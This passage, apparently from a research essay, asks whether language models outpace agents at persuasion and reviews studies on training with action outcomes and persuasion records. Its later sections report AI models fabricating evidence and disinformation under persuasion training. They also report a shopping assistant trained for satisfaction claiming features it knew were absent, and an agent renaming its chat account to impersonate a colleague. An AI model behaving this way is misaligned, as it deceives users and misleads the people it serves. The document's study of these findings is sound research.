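Dividing the results into quarters gives every trial the same starting uncertainty, two bits, and prevents a model from scoring well by always naming the most common result. It also removes the need to invent wrong answers, whose difficulty strongly affected the scores that Chae and colleagues reported.

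The two kinds of result could still differ in how much anybody could possibly know in advance. A packing trial might come out the same way every time, whereas an email trial depends partly on who opens their inbox that morning. The researchers would therefore repeat some trials to estimate the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect forecaster. The score could then be

skill = (H − L) / (H − N),

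where H is the starting uncertainty, N is the uncertainty that nobody can remove, and L is the model's average loss, meaning the average of −log₂ p when p is the probability it gave to the actual result. Skill is 0 for a forecaster that knows only the base rates and 1 for a perfect one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that N is 1 bit for emails and 0.2 bits for packing, and that the model's average loss is 1.6 bits for emails and 1.28 for packing. Its skill is then 0.4 in both cases. The model has removed more uncertainty about packing (0.72 bits, compared with 0.4 for emails), but there was also more that it could remove (1.8 bits, compared with 1).

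People should take the test too, with the same descriptions and incentives. Marketers could forecast the email trials, warehouse managers could forecast the packing trials, and people with no experience of either could forecast both. If the marketers' skill was 0.3 and the managers' was 0.6, a model that scored 0.4 on both would do better than the experts on messages and worse on actions. That would resemble the lead in persuasion that needs explaining, even though the model scored the same on both.

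Even if models clearly predicted reactions to messages better than the results of actions, that would not show that pretraining text caused the difference. Researchers would need to test models before post-training, because developers now add so many action traces at that stage. They could also use larger models to repeat Wettig and colleagues' comparison of differently filtered versions of the same web text. If the balance of text matters, the difference should shrink as the share of replies in the training text falls.

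### The nearest existing tests

Nobody appears to have run a test that meets these conditions, but *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) could support part of one. It puts 258 experiments on everyday reasoning, covering physical events as well as other people's thoughts and feelings, into a common format and tests 50 models on them. On the experiments presented as text, the best model's answers had an average R² of 0.59 with people's answers, compared with 0.93 when one half of the human participants was used to predict the other. However, models are always scored against human judgement, so a model does well on a question about colliding balls by agreeing with what people expect, whether or not the balls would really behave that way.

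*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) comes closer, because its questions have right answers and the same format in every subject. Each item pairs two situations with two statements, and each statement fits only one of the situations. For example, if Ali dropped the cup, it is moving toward the ground, and if Ali lifted it, it is moving away. In a social item, one person is polite or rude to another, and the matching statements are that the first person is respecting or insulting the second. Because both statements appear with both situations, a model gains nothing by choosing whichever statement is more common in text.

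Because of reporting bias, Ivanova and colleagues had reason to expect models to do better on social subjects. Across 20 open models, the best and worst results fit this expectation, with performance highest on social interactions and lowest on spatial relations, such as left and right. Every model did worse overall than people did on the same 4,374 items.

That is the most direct support for the claim from any matched test, but it is weak. The models date from 2024 or earlier and had at most 70 billion parameters. Many items also don't test knowledge of consequences. For example, knowing that a rude person is insulting somebody is close to knowing what "rude" means, and working out that the piano is on Ali's right after Ali turns left depends more on geometry than on experience with pianos. The models' accuracy also depended strongly on sentence length and word frequency, which had little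 or no effect on people's accuracy. Some of the gap between social and spatial questions may therefore come from the wording.

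## What happens when the missing records are added to training?

Training small language models on the results of actions makes them better agents, and training them on records of past persuasion makes them better persuaders. The gain in persuasion is some evidence against the claim that text already teaches models the effects of messages.

If text covers the effects of messages but leaves out the results of actions, adding action traces to training should help agents a great deal, while adding records of persuasion should help persuaders only a little. But replies seldom show whether anyone changed their mind, so text also lacks measurements of persuasion, and adding those should help too.

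### Trying what the expert did not do

Developers often teach an agent by imitation. They collect demonstrations from an expert, either a person or a stronger model, and train the agent to choose the expert's action in each situation. The demonstrations don't show what the other actions would have done.

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the agent try those other actions. At each point in a demonstration, the agent proposed several actions that differed from the expert's. The researchers carried out each one in the environment and saved the result, such as a new web page or an error message, without needing anyone to score it.

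They then trained the agent on these results in one of two ways. In the prediction method, the agent learned to predict the result of an action in a given situation, then learned from the expert's demonstrations as usual. In the reflection method, the agent compared the results of its own action and the expert's, and wrote an explanation of why the expert's was better. It then learned to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action. Suppose a shopper has $20 to spend, the expert clicks on a blue shirt for $15, and the agent tries a red one for $30. The agent would write that the red shirt is the right style but over budget.

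The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The figures are success rates in percent, except for the search task, where they measure how closely the answers match the correct ones.

| Benchmark | Before training | Imitation | With prediction | With reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (simple experiments) | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
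| TravelPlanner (planning trips) | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (using software tools) | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (using tools for customers) | 6.0 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (answering by searching) | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (using websites) | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| **Average** | **7.8** | **37.2** | **42.5** | **44.5** |

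Both methods also beat imitation on every benchmark for the study's two other small models, with the same number of training steps. Across all three models, the gains ranged from 0.6 to 18.4 points. The advantage also held on WebArena for a model with 70 billion parameters. On the three benchmarks where the researchers added reinforcement learning afterwards, the advantage shrank in some cases, but imitation never scored higher.

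That is good evidence that outcomes help, but adding the results of other actions raised the average by only 5 to 7 points, after demonstrations of what to do had raised it by 29. We would expect a larger gain from the results if missing outcomes were the main thing holding these agents back.

Learning from outcomes helped more when the agent had less to imitate. On ALFWorld tasks unlike those in training, learning to predict outcomes raised the success rate from 63.3% to 78.1%, almost three times the gain on familiar tasks. An agent that also learned from outcomes did better with an eighth of the WebShop demonstrations, or half of the ALFWorld ones, than an agent that imitated all of them.

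The prediction method kept improving as the agent tried more alternative actions in each situation, which fits the earlier point that a learner needs to see different actions from the same starting point. The reflection method worked best with two to four alternatives. With more, some of the agent's own choices also led to success, which left less to explain about why the expert's choice was better.

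### Did the outcomes do the work?

An agent that tries extra actions gets their outcomes, more text to learn from, and a list of things the expert didn't do. Zhang and colleagues ran two comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld that help separate the effects of these three.

Explanations only helped when they were based on something that had happened. In one experiment, the model wrote reasons for the expert's actions without trying any alternatives. Compared with plain imitation, training on those reasons lowered the agent's success rate from 47.3% to 25.0% on WebShop and from 80.5% to 74.2% on ALFWorld, possibly because some of the reasons contained invented facts.

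The other comparison used the same alternative actions but left out their results. The model learned to prefer the expert's action to its own through a method called direct preference optimisation. Success rose to 53.1% on WebShop and 82.8% on ALFWorld, compared with 58.6% and 85.9% for the agent that learned to predict results.

Knowing which actions to avoid was therefore enough to get roughly half of the gain, and the rest seems to come from seeing what those actions led to. The split is approximate because the preference training was unstable, and Zhang and colleagues had to report its scores from just before it collapsed.

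### A trillion tokens of traces

Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team used traces on a much larger scale to train Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and added them well before post-training (*CWM*, 2025). The team first trained the model on 8 trillion tokens of ordinary text and code. In a further stage of 5 trillion tokens, about 30% of the data recorded what programs and commands do.

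Some of these records trace a Python program line by line, listing the value of each variable after every step. If a program sets y to 1, then repeatedly adds to y the product of y and a counter that runs from 0 to 2, the trace would show y starting at 1, staying at 1, then rising to 2 and 6. The team traced more than 120 million short Python functions and had another language model retell tens of millions of the traces in plain English.

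The other records came from an agent working on real software projects. It tried to fix both reported bugs and bugs that the team had inserted by, for example, swapping two variables or deleting part of a function. This produced 3 million sessions in about 3,000 projects. The team kept the failed sessions so that the model would learn how the computer responds to all sorts of commands. It also trained the model to predict the computer's output as well as the agent's commands, whereas the standard recipe for agents trains only on the commands. It skipped a random half of the outputs because they were repetitive.

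The finished model correctly predicted the output of short Python functions 94.3% of the time. It also fixed 65.8% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software problems, when it could write several solutions and submit the most promising. These scores compared well with those of other open models of its size in 2025. But we can't tell from them how much the traces contributed, because the same training stage also included more ordinary code and other new material, and reinforcement learning came later. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues are much smaller but provide better evidence of cause and effect.

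The Code World Model is more useful as evidence about how much of this data can be produced. About 1.5 trillion of the 13 trillion tokens in the two stages, or roughly 11%, were data of this kind. Reply pages happen to make up the same share of cleaned web text. In software, a developer can evidently make up for the imbalance in human writing by running enough programs.

### Habits that traces also teach

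An agent can improve at a task by learning what its actions do, or just by learning which commands usually appear in that environment. Both raise its score as long as the environment stays the same.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, separated the two by renaming the actions, using synonyms in one test and meaningless symbols in another. The tasks stayed the same, and the instructions still explained what every action did, so an agent that understood the explanations should still have been able to complete the tasks.

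Agents without this training mostly did. Trained agents often did not. One, called AgentLM, had learned from recorded sessions on WebShop and other environments. The middle-sized version scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, improved slightly when the names changed. (There were exceptions. GPT-5-mini coped with the synonyms but almost completely failed with the symbols.)

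Gu and colleagues also tested four open models before and after training them. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld, with the two renamed versions averaged.

| Model | Original names, before training | Original names, after | New names, before training | New names, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.5 | 30.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.5 | 46.0 | 26.0 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.0 | 51.0 | 49.5 | 37.0 |
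| Qwen3 14B | 50.5 | 55.0 | 47.0 | 40.0 |

With the original names, training helped all four models. With new names, it helped one of them by a point or two and made the others worse. Some of the failing agents kept using the old names in their commands. A developer who looked only at the original scores would have concluded that Qwen3 8B had learned something about households, when it had become worse at household tasks that used unfamiliar words. ALFWorld was a bad case, and in other environments the trained agents often still did better than their untrained versions.

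This affects how to interpret the 29 points that demonstrations added in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Before training on demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B completed none of the WebShop tasks, but it surely knew something about shopping, so at least part of its trouble must have been producing the right commands in the right form. There is less reason to doubt the further gain from outcomes, since both agents in the comparison had seen the same demonstrations. Some doubt remains because the unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks used the usual commands, so they don't test whether the agent would cope with new ones.

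### Logs that show one action per page

Saved sessions also show only the action somebody took at each step. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) describes a way to recover some of the missing alternatives from existing logs. Different sessions on the same website often pass through the same page and leave it by different links. By merging these pages, the researchers turned 2,839 sessions into 7,730 decision points with known results for more than one action.

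They used these points to train an 8-billion-parameter model to describe what an action would lead to. A second model was given the description and two real pages, one that followed the action and one that followed a different action, and had to pick the page that matched the description. It wasn't shown the action, so it could succeed only if the description included something that set the right page apart. The first model was rewarded whenever the second chose correctly.

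The trained model's descriptions identified the right page 80.8% of the time, up from 62.9% before training. A copy trained on the same data in the usual way, by writing out the entire next page, scored 47.8%, slightly below chance. Most of a page stays the same after a click, so most of that training went into copying text that hadn't changed.

The 33-point difference came entirely from how the researchers used the records, so we can't predict how much a model will learn from the outcomes in a corpus just by counting them. Ordinary next-token prediction may leave much of their value unused, and the same could be true of long web pages in pretraining data.

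The descriptions also helped an agent choose what to do. GPT-4o completed 13.9% of WebArena-Lite tasks when it picked one action at a time, 21.8% when it proposed five and picked the best, and 28.5% when it could also read the predicted result of each. The benchmark has 165 tasks, so the predictions added 11 successes. This gain is useful, but it could easily have been larger or smaller on a different set of tasks. The training sessions also came from the same family of websites as the benchmark.

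A stronger agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, benefited less from being told what would happen next. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, a model trained on traces advised Claude, whose weights the researchers could not change.

| Advice given to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ScienceWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 72.7 |
| What the next step will show | 58.5 | 73.1 |
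| What will happen up to the next subgoal | 66.7 | 74.1 |
| What will happen in the rest of the task | 65.6 | 71.1 |
| Warnings, only when failure looks likely | 78.9 | 80.4 |

Claude could apparently guess most immediate results already. The useful advice was about plans that looked reasonable but were going to fail. To produce it, the researchers compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and had another model mark where the failed ones went wrong. They then trained the adviser further by rewarding it when Claude succeeded, so the records of failure don't explain all of the improvement. Still, the failed attempts that writers usually leave out seem to have helped far more here than a fuller account of what each click does.

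### Training on conversations that changed minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest attempt to add persuasion records to training. The study, which also identified the strategy later used against champion debaters, tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. As in the later contests, participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation. The study used 707 statements, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

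The study used early conversations to train models for later ones in two ways. In supervised training, models learned to imitate the AI's side of 9,270 highly persuasive conversations, with no failures for comparison.

The second method used a reward model, which is a model that scores another model's output. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuaded a participant would be, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it scored as most persuasive. This method did not train the persuader, so the added information about outcomes affected only which reply was chosen.

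Hackenburg and colleagues report the effect of each method for two sizes of Llama 3.1 in a supplement to the version accepted by *Science*. They measure the effect in points of attitude change compared with a control group.

| Model | Neither method | Supervised training | Selection by reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

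Averaged over the two models, selection added 2.3 points, while supervised training added 0.3, which could have been chance. The small model became about 50% more persuasive and matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.6 in the same round of tests.

This is a large effect from records that models shouldn't need if the strong version of the claim is true. But the reward model was built from GPT-4o, which is much more capable than Llama 3.1 8B and might have been good at picking persuasive replies before it was trained on any outcomes. The experiment had no group in which an ordinary GPT-4o picked the replies, so we can't tell how much of the 2.3 points came from the 56,283 conversations.

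Extra checkable claims don't seem to explain much of the gain in persuasion. Selection added about 1.2 of them per conversation for the Llama models, and across the study's different instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. On that basis, the added claims account for roughly a seventh of the gain. Selection also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, while supervised training raised it by 4.9.

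The leading commercial models gained much less, with selection adding an average of 0.6 points to an effect of 9.8 for versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. This is closer to what the claim predicts. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which would leave the reward model with less to choose from. They also point out that all the candidate replies followed the same instructed strategy, so a reward model that could choose between strategies might do better.

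A limit on how far people can be persuaded is a less likely reason. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and other settings would shift attitudes by 15.9 points, well above what any of the commercial models achieved on average. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 made it 3.5 points more persuasive, more than five times what selection added to the commercial models.

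### What a written instruction can do

A one-sentence instruction increased persuasion about as much as the reward model did. Models told to persuade with facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

This is weaker evidence than it first seems that pretraining had already taught the skill. The instruction contained no new knowledge about how to argue, but somebody had to know which instruction to give. The researchers took their strategies from research on persuasion, and some recommended strategies backfired. Models told to practise deep canvassing, in which a persuader draws people out about their own experiences, did 1.5 points worse than models with the basic instruction. Those told to appeal to the listener's moral values did 0.8 points worse.

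Training a model on all of this literature would have given it good arguments for each strategy, but researchers needed thousands of measured conversations to find out which one worked best for an AI talking to British adults. Records of persuasion can therefore be useful without teaching a model any new skill, because its developer can learn from them which of its existing skills to ask for.

### The opposite pattern with written arguments

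A smaller experiment seems to contradict the results from Britain. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Participants rated each statement before and after reading. Most of the texts came from successive versions of one model, a modified Llama 3.1 8B, and the rest came from GPT-4 or were neutral.

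Supervised training on persuasive arguments increased the model's effect by d = 0.30, or three tenths of the typical spread between participants. Dalmiere and colleagues then used measured outcomes, pairing arguments for the same claim and training the model to prefer the one that had moved readers' ratings more. This added d = 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

So in one experiment good examples helped and outcomes did not, while in the other it was the reverse. Several differences could explain this.

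The models differed in their earlier training. The Llama models in the British study had already been trained for general conversation, so imitating good conversations may have taught them little. Dalmiere's model could already write arguments, but its most recent training had been on web pages, not on short arguments for a given claim. Some of the benefit of supervised training may therefore have come from practising the task's format, as it did for agents.

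The outcome data were also much weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues used tens of thousands of conversations, and their reward model could score each reply based on what the participant had just said. Dalmiere and colleagues built their pairs from the same written arguments they had used for supervised training. The pairs seem to compare individual readers' responses. If so, many arguments may have counted as "better" only because a more agreeable person read them.

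The estimate is also imprecise. With about 175 people in each group, the difference of 0.03 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.24, so the outcomes could have helped almost as much as the examples. Dalmiere and colleagues note that they would need a different analysis to show that the extra stage had no effect, and that they didn't preregister the study. GPT-4's texts also persuaded readers no more than the neutral texts did, which is odd because many other experiments have found GPT-4 persuasive. I put much more weight on the British results.

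### How well the prediction holds up

The largest persuasion study and the study of agents trying alternative actions both used Llama 3.1 8B, which allows a rough comparison. In both, researchers first had a model imitate good examples, then added information about outcomes.

| | Before | After good examples | After adding outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an agent (average score on eight benchmarks) | 7.8 | 37.2 | 42.5 to 44.5 |
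| As a persuader (points of attitude change) | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.1 |

The two rows use different units, so comparisons within a row are more informative than comparisons between rows. Good examples greatly improved the agent and hardly changed the persuader, as we would expect from the claim if ordinary training already includes plenty of conversation. But the examples showed what to do, and part of the agent's improvement came from learning to issue valid commands. The claim is about information on outcomes, which helped both the agent and the persuader. It helped the persuader more in proportion to what the model could already do.

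More capable models gained fairly little from records of outcomes, whether the records covered actions or messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained between 0.4 and 3.9 points from predictions of what it would see next, and commercial persuaders gained 0.6 points from selection. Weak models benefited from both kinds of record, but strong ones needed a better use for them, such as warning of failures. A model's existing knowledge seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the records concerned people or things.

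The prediction about agents is therefore right but overstated. The prediction about persuaders is wrong for small models and roughly right for the leading models of early 2025. These results count somewhat against the strong form of the claim, but they fit the narrower view rather well, since text also contains few measurements of persuasion.

None of these studies matched the amounts of data on messages and actions, and doing so would take a lot of people's time. At nine minutes each, the 56,283 conversations behind the reward model took about 8,400 hours, whereas Meta traced more than 120 million functions without any participants. If researchers had collected that many persuasion outcomes, the gain might have been larger, or it might have levelled off long before then. The scores also have different limits. An agent that already completes 80% of its tasks can gain at most 20 percentage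 points, but nobody knows how far a conversation could move the average person.

A fairer experiment would start with several copies of the same model, before any post-training, and give them equal amounts of traces or of conversations with measured attitude change. For each kind of record, one copy would get the real outcomes and another would get the same outcomes shuffled among the actions or messages. Both would learn the formats, vocabulary and usual moves, but only the first could learn which actions or messages led to which outcomes. Since shuffled outcomes might do harm, a third copy should get the records with the outcomes removed. If text already teaches the effects of messages, training on real outcomes should make the agent perform much better than both its comparison copies, but the persuader barely better than its own.

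## What else could explain a lead of persuasion over autonomy?

Models might be better at persuasion than at autonomous work simply because conversations are short, mistakes in them are easy to recover from, and supplying more facts helps to persuade people. Agents do best at software, where records of results are plentiful, as the claim about text predicts. But programs can also check code automatically, which has let developers train agents on huge numbers of scored attempts. The limited evidence from fields with only one of these advantages suggests that written records affect how well a model performs at first, while automatic checks affect how much it improves from there.

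### Errors over a long task

Persuasion could also lead because conversations have fewer steps than autonomous tasks, and so fewer chances to fail. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the whole attempt. It then completes n steps with probability 0.99ⁿ. A conversation of six turns, the median when Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against debaters and other human persuaders, would be free of errors 94% of the time. A task of 100 steps would be free of errors only 37% of the time. A model equally good at talking and acting would therefore look far better at talking. If length is the whole explanation, the lead should vanish when conversations and tasks have the same number of steps. If it also matters that text records the effects of messages more densely than the results of actions, some of the lead should remain.

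The calculation underestimates the chance of success for an agent that can repair its errors. If the agent repairs a share r of them, its chance of success becomes (1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))ⁿ.

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 6 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 37% |
| 17% | 95% | 43% |
| 50% | 97% | 61% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% |

The 17% comes from a comparison of three models cited in *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks. The strongest model corrected 16.7% of its own errors without help, and the weakest, GPT-3.5, corrected 26.8%, perhaps because more of its errors were easy to correct. The survey found better results when models had an external check. An agent writing software can usually run the program to check whether it works, so it should get further down the table than one planning an event.

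Agents can also miss visible errors. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically came about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the end, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In an example from another collection, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

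The study included only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents recover and succeed. More than half of the runs came from a group with a median length of nine steps, so agents can get lost even in short tasks.

Errors aren't independent either. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures by hand and estimated that earlier errors contributed to later ones in roughly 48% of failures on ALFWorld's household tasks, 33% on WebShop and 20% on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. They acknowledge that judging which steps were correct is subjective.

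Success also depends heavily on the particular task. METR reports that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each of METR's six attempts at a task had the same 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have succeeded every time on only about one task in 64. Many failures therefore seem to come from something specific that the model can't do, rather than from accumulated bad luck. Task length is still part of the explanation, but a smaller part than the simple multiplication suggests.

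### What a mistake costs

Even if a model makes mistakes equally often in conversations and projects, the mistakes may do less harm in conversations. A listener can ignore a weak argument and be persuaded by the next one, whereas deleting the wrong file may end a project.

An AI can persuade people even when many of its claims are wrong. In the most persuasive conditions of the 2025 study of 19 models by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate. When the researchers told a Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose, but its persuasive effect did not change significantly. An agent, by contrast, would probably finish few projects if 30% of its commands were wrong.

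If tolerance for mistakes matters this much, agents should do best where they can undo their actions. The difference between software and robotics fits this prediction. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file, but *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) points out that nobody can restore a physical room to its earlier state after a collision. Software agents lose this protection once they affect something outside their workspace. In the Alex Turner case, restoring the agent's state would not have changed the account's name back.

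Some of the tolerance for mistakes in conversation probably comes from how researchers test persuasion, since participants had nothing to lose by believing a false claim. A customer who catches a salesperson in a lie may leave, and a negotiator who insults the other side may not get another meeting. Mistakes might therefore matter much more when persuasion takes several weeks than in a single short chat.

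### Barnes's argument about feedback

Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, argued in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that persuasion suits machine learning because each attempt is short and feedback is plentiful. A company can show different advertisements to different users and compare the results, or pay people to talk to a model and then report their opinions. Barnes calculated that $100 million would buy about 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. That is more than 500 times the number Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model.

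Her argument concerns the signals available for training. It would hold even if nobody had ever written down a reply to an argument, because a developer could collect the replies as training went along. The claim about text predicts that a model will already be persuasive after pretraining, whereas Barnes's argument predicts that it will become persuasive once somebody trains it for that. (Barnes did also say that skilled human persuaders give models something good to imitate, which depends on records.)

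Barnes noted that the feedback people give just after a conversation may not reflect what they believe, and that it is harder to collect a lot of data on whether a change of opinion lasts or affects what they do. But she thought that even a reward based on people's opinions several days later would be much easier to learn from than one for acting in the world over days or years.

She also gave only a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would be possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and called her numbers very made-up. To meet her standard, the AI would have to get about half of the people who talked to it to trust it over other sources for the next few days, even though they knew it might lie. That is much harder than changing someone's rating of a policy proposal.

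Simulated listeners are an easy source of feedback, and models do learn from it. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes rewarding small models for changing the belief of a stubborn simulated listener. Training raised the average belief change from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. In games based on records from the Old Bailey, a London court, the models also invented more evidence, going from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six.

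The gains were much smaller when *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation.

These experiments are weak evidence about people. One tactic that became more common in the first set was simply urging the listener to update its belief, which may work far better on a language model than on a voter. Using simulated listeners also makes written records relevant again, because a language model learned from text how people respond.

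Barnes's argument explains why persuasion might precede long-term planning, but not why it should precede programming. Running a program takes seconds, costs very little and needs no participants, so feedback is even more plentiful for short software tasks than for conversations. Agents are especially good at software that a program can test, as we would expect if feedback matters most.

### Training on approval

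Chatbots may also have become more persuasive without anyone intending it. In post-training, developers often use people's ratings to reward the answers that users like. If people like answers that sound convincing, this training will teach models to sound convincing.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured something close to this with a simulated shopping assistant built on Llama 3 8B. They compared the assistant before and after training it for user satisfaction. In each test, a customer wanted a particular feature, and the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product.

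| What the assistant knew | Said the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. They concluded that training had mainly made the model less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. The way the assistant talked changed a lot, but the comparison did not measure whether customers believed what it said.

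Other research suggests how approval might lead to persuasion. According to *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), earlier studies found that models built to imitate human ratings favour longer answers, and that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. Long, assertive answers have room for many claims, and making many claims worked best in the British persuasion experiments.

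People's preference for agreement would reduce persuasion's lead, since a persuader has to contradict the listener, but this preference seems weaker than many accounts assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human ratings and found that the preferred answers were only modestly more agreeable. In one set, raters often marked answers down for agreeing.

The best evidence that post-training affects persuasion comes from two versions of GPT-4o, which Hackenburg and colleagues describe as equal in scale and different only in post-training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. They estimate that using 100 times as much computing power in pretraining would add only 3.2 points. The newer version's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower. However, the researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, so they can't attribute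 the gain to training on approval.

Pretraining matters too. Among models post-trained in the same way, each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.8 points. Those models differed in both size and the amount of text they had read, so the result does not show what kind of text helped. To isolate the effect of training on approval, somebody would have to measure how much the same model changes people's attitudes before and after that training alone.

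### More facts, faster

A model can also win an argument by supplying more information than a person could type. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of checkable claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among models that commercial developers had post-trained.

Supplying claims requires broad knowledge and fast writing, but no record of who persuaded whom. A model that had read encyclopedias, news reports and government statistics would have most of the material it needed, even if it had never seen a reply. The claim that text records the effects of messages more densely than the results of actions gives no reason to expect the AI's lead to depend on speed. Yet in the contests with debaters, the lead disappeared when the AI had to write at their pace and length.

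This is the best explanation of why AI beats expert persuaders, but it doesn't explain why the slowed-down AI still tied with them.

Conversations were more persuasive than a single 200-word message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. This may be because a conversation has room for more facts, because it lets the model answer objections, or both.

Speed is less useful in autonomous work than in a debate, where twice as many words may mean twice as many arguments. Extra commands help a project only if they are the right ones, and an agent that makes more attempts needs some way to tell which one succeeded. If AI's lead comes from volume, it should be smallest in conversations where facts matter little, such as calming an angry neighbour or haggling over a sofa.

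### Why software doesn't settle the question

Software seems at first to support the claim about text, because code leaves unusually dense records of actions and results, and agents are better at software than at almost any other kind of long task.

But software also suits reinforcement learning, because a program can test and score each attempt automatically. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* lists four conditions behind the success of digital agents: models can read and write the interface directly, outcomes are easy to verify, data are abundant, and environments are easy to copy and reset. Programming meets all four, so we can't tell from its success alone which matters most.

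Agents' recent progress suggests that feedback may explain the lead. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from 2026, calculates that agents' time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026 is still about tenfold growth a year.

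People can't have written enough new accounts of programming in two or three years to explain that acceleration, which suggests that human writing was not the limit. But reinforcement learning also creates new records, and developers can reuse successful attempts as examples. The acceleration therefore doesn't show whether models improved more from the scores or from the new experience.

Automatic checks can also be unreliable. *SWE-RM* (2025) notes that most software tasks used in training come from automated pipelines whose tests nobody has checked, so the feedback may be wrong. Long tasks also take more time to run, which limits how many attempts a model can learn from.

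### Missing records, easy checks

The most useful fields to compare are those where one condition holds and the other doesn't. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) provides one such comparison by estimating horizons from published benchmark scores. The best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, science questions and contest mathematics, but their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate websites and desktop programs.

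Task length can't explain that gap, because a horizon already measures success by length. Automatic checking doesn't explain it either, since programs also score the computer-use benchmarks. The scarcity of written records of clicks and menus could explain it, but so could models' poor visual perception. The OSWorld paper, which tests models on desktop software, attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Models also had short horizons on WebArena, where they can read pages as text, so inaccurate clicking probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

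Computer-use horizons were nevertheless growing about as fast as those for software, and were roughly two years behind. If they doubled every four months, they would take just under two years to make up a fiftyfold difference. If missing records caused the gap, they delayed progress in computer use without permanently limiting it.

Contest mathematics complicates the claim about text. Its problems don't involve acting on a room or a computer, yet METR found that time horizons for one set of contest problems doubled about every three months, compared with about four months for its own software tasks. Models had plenty of written solutions to learn from, and a program can easily check a final answer. Models evidently don't need records of how actions change an environment to do well on tasks that involve no such actions.

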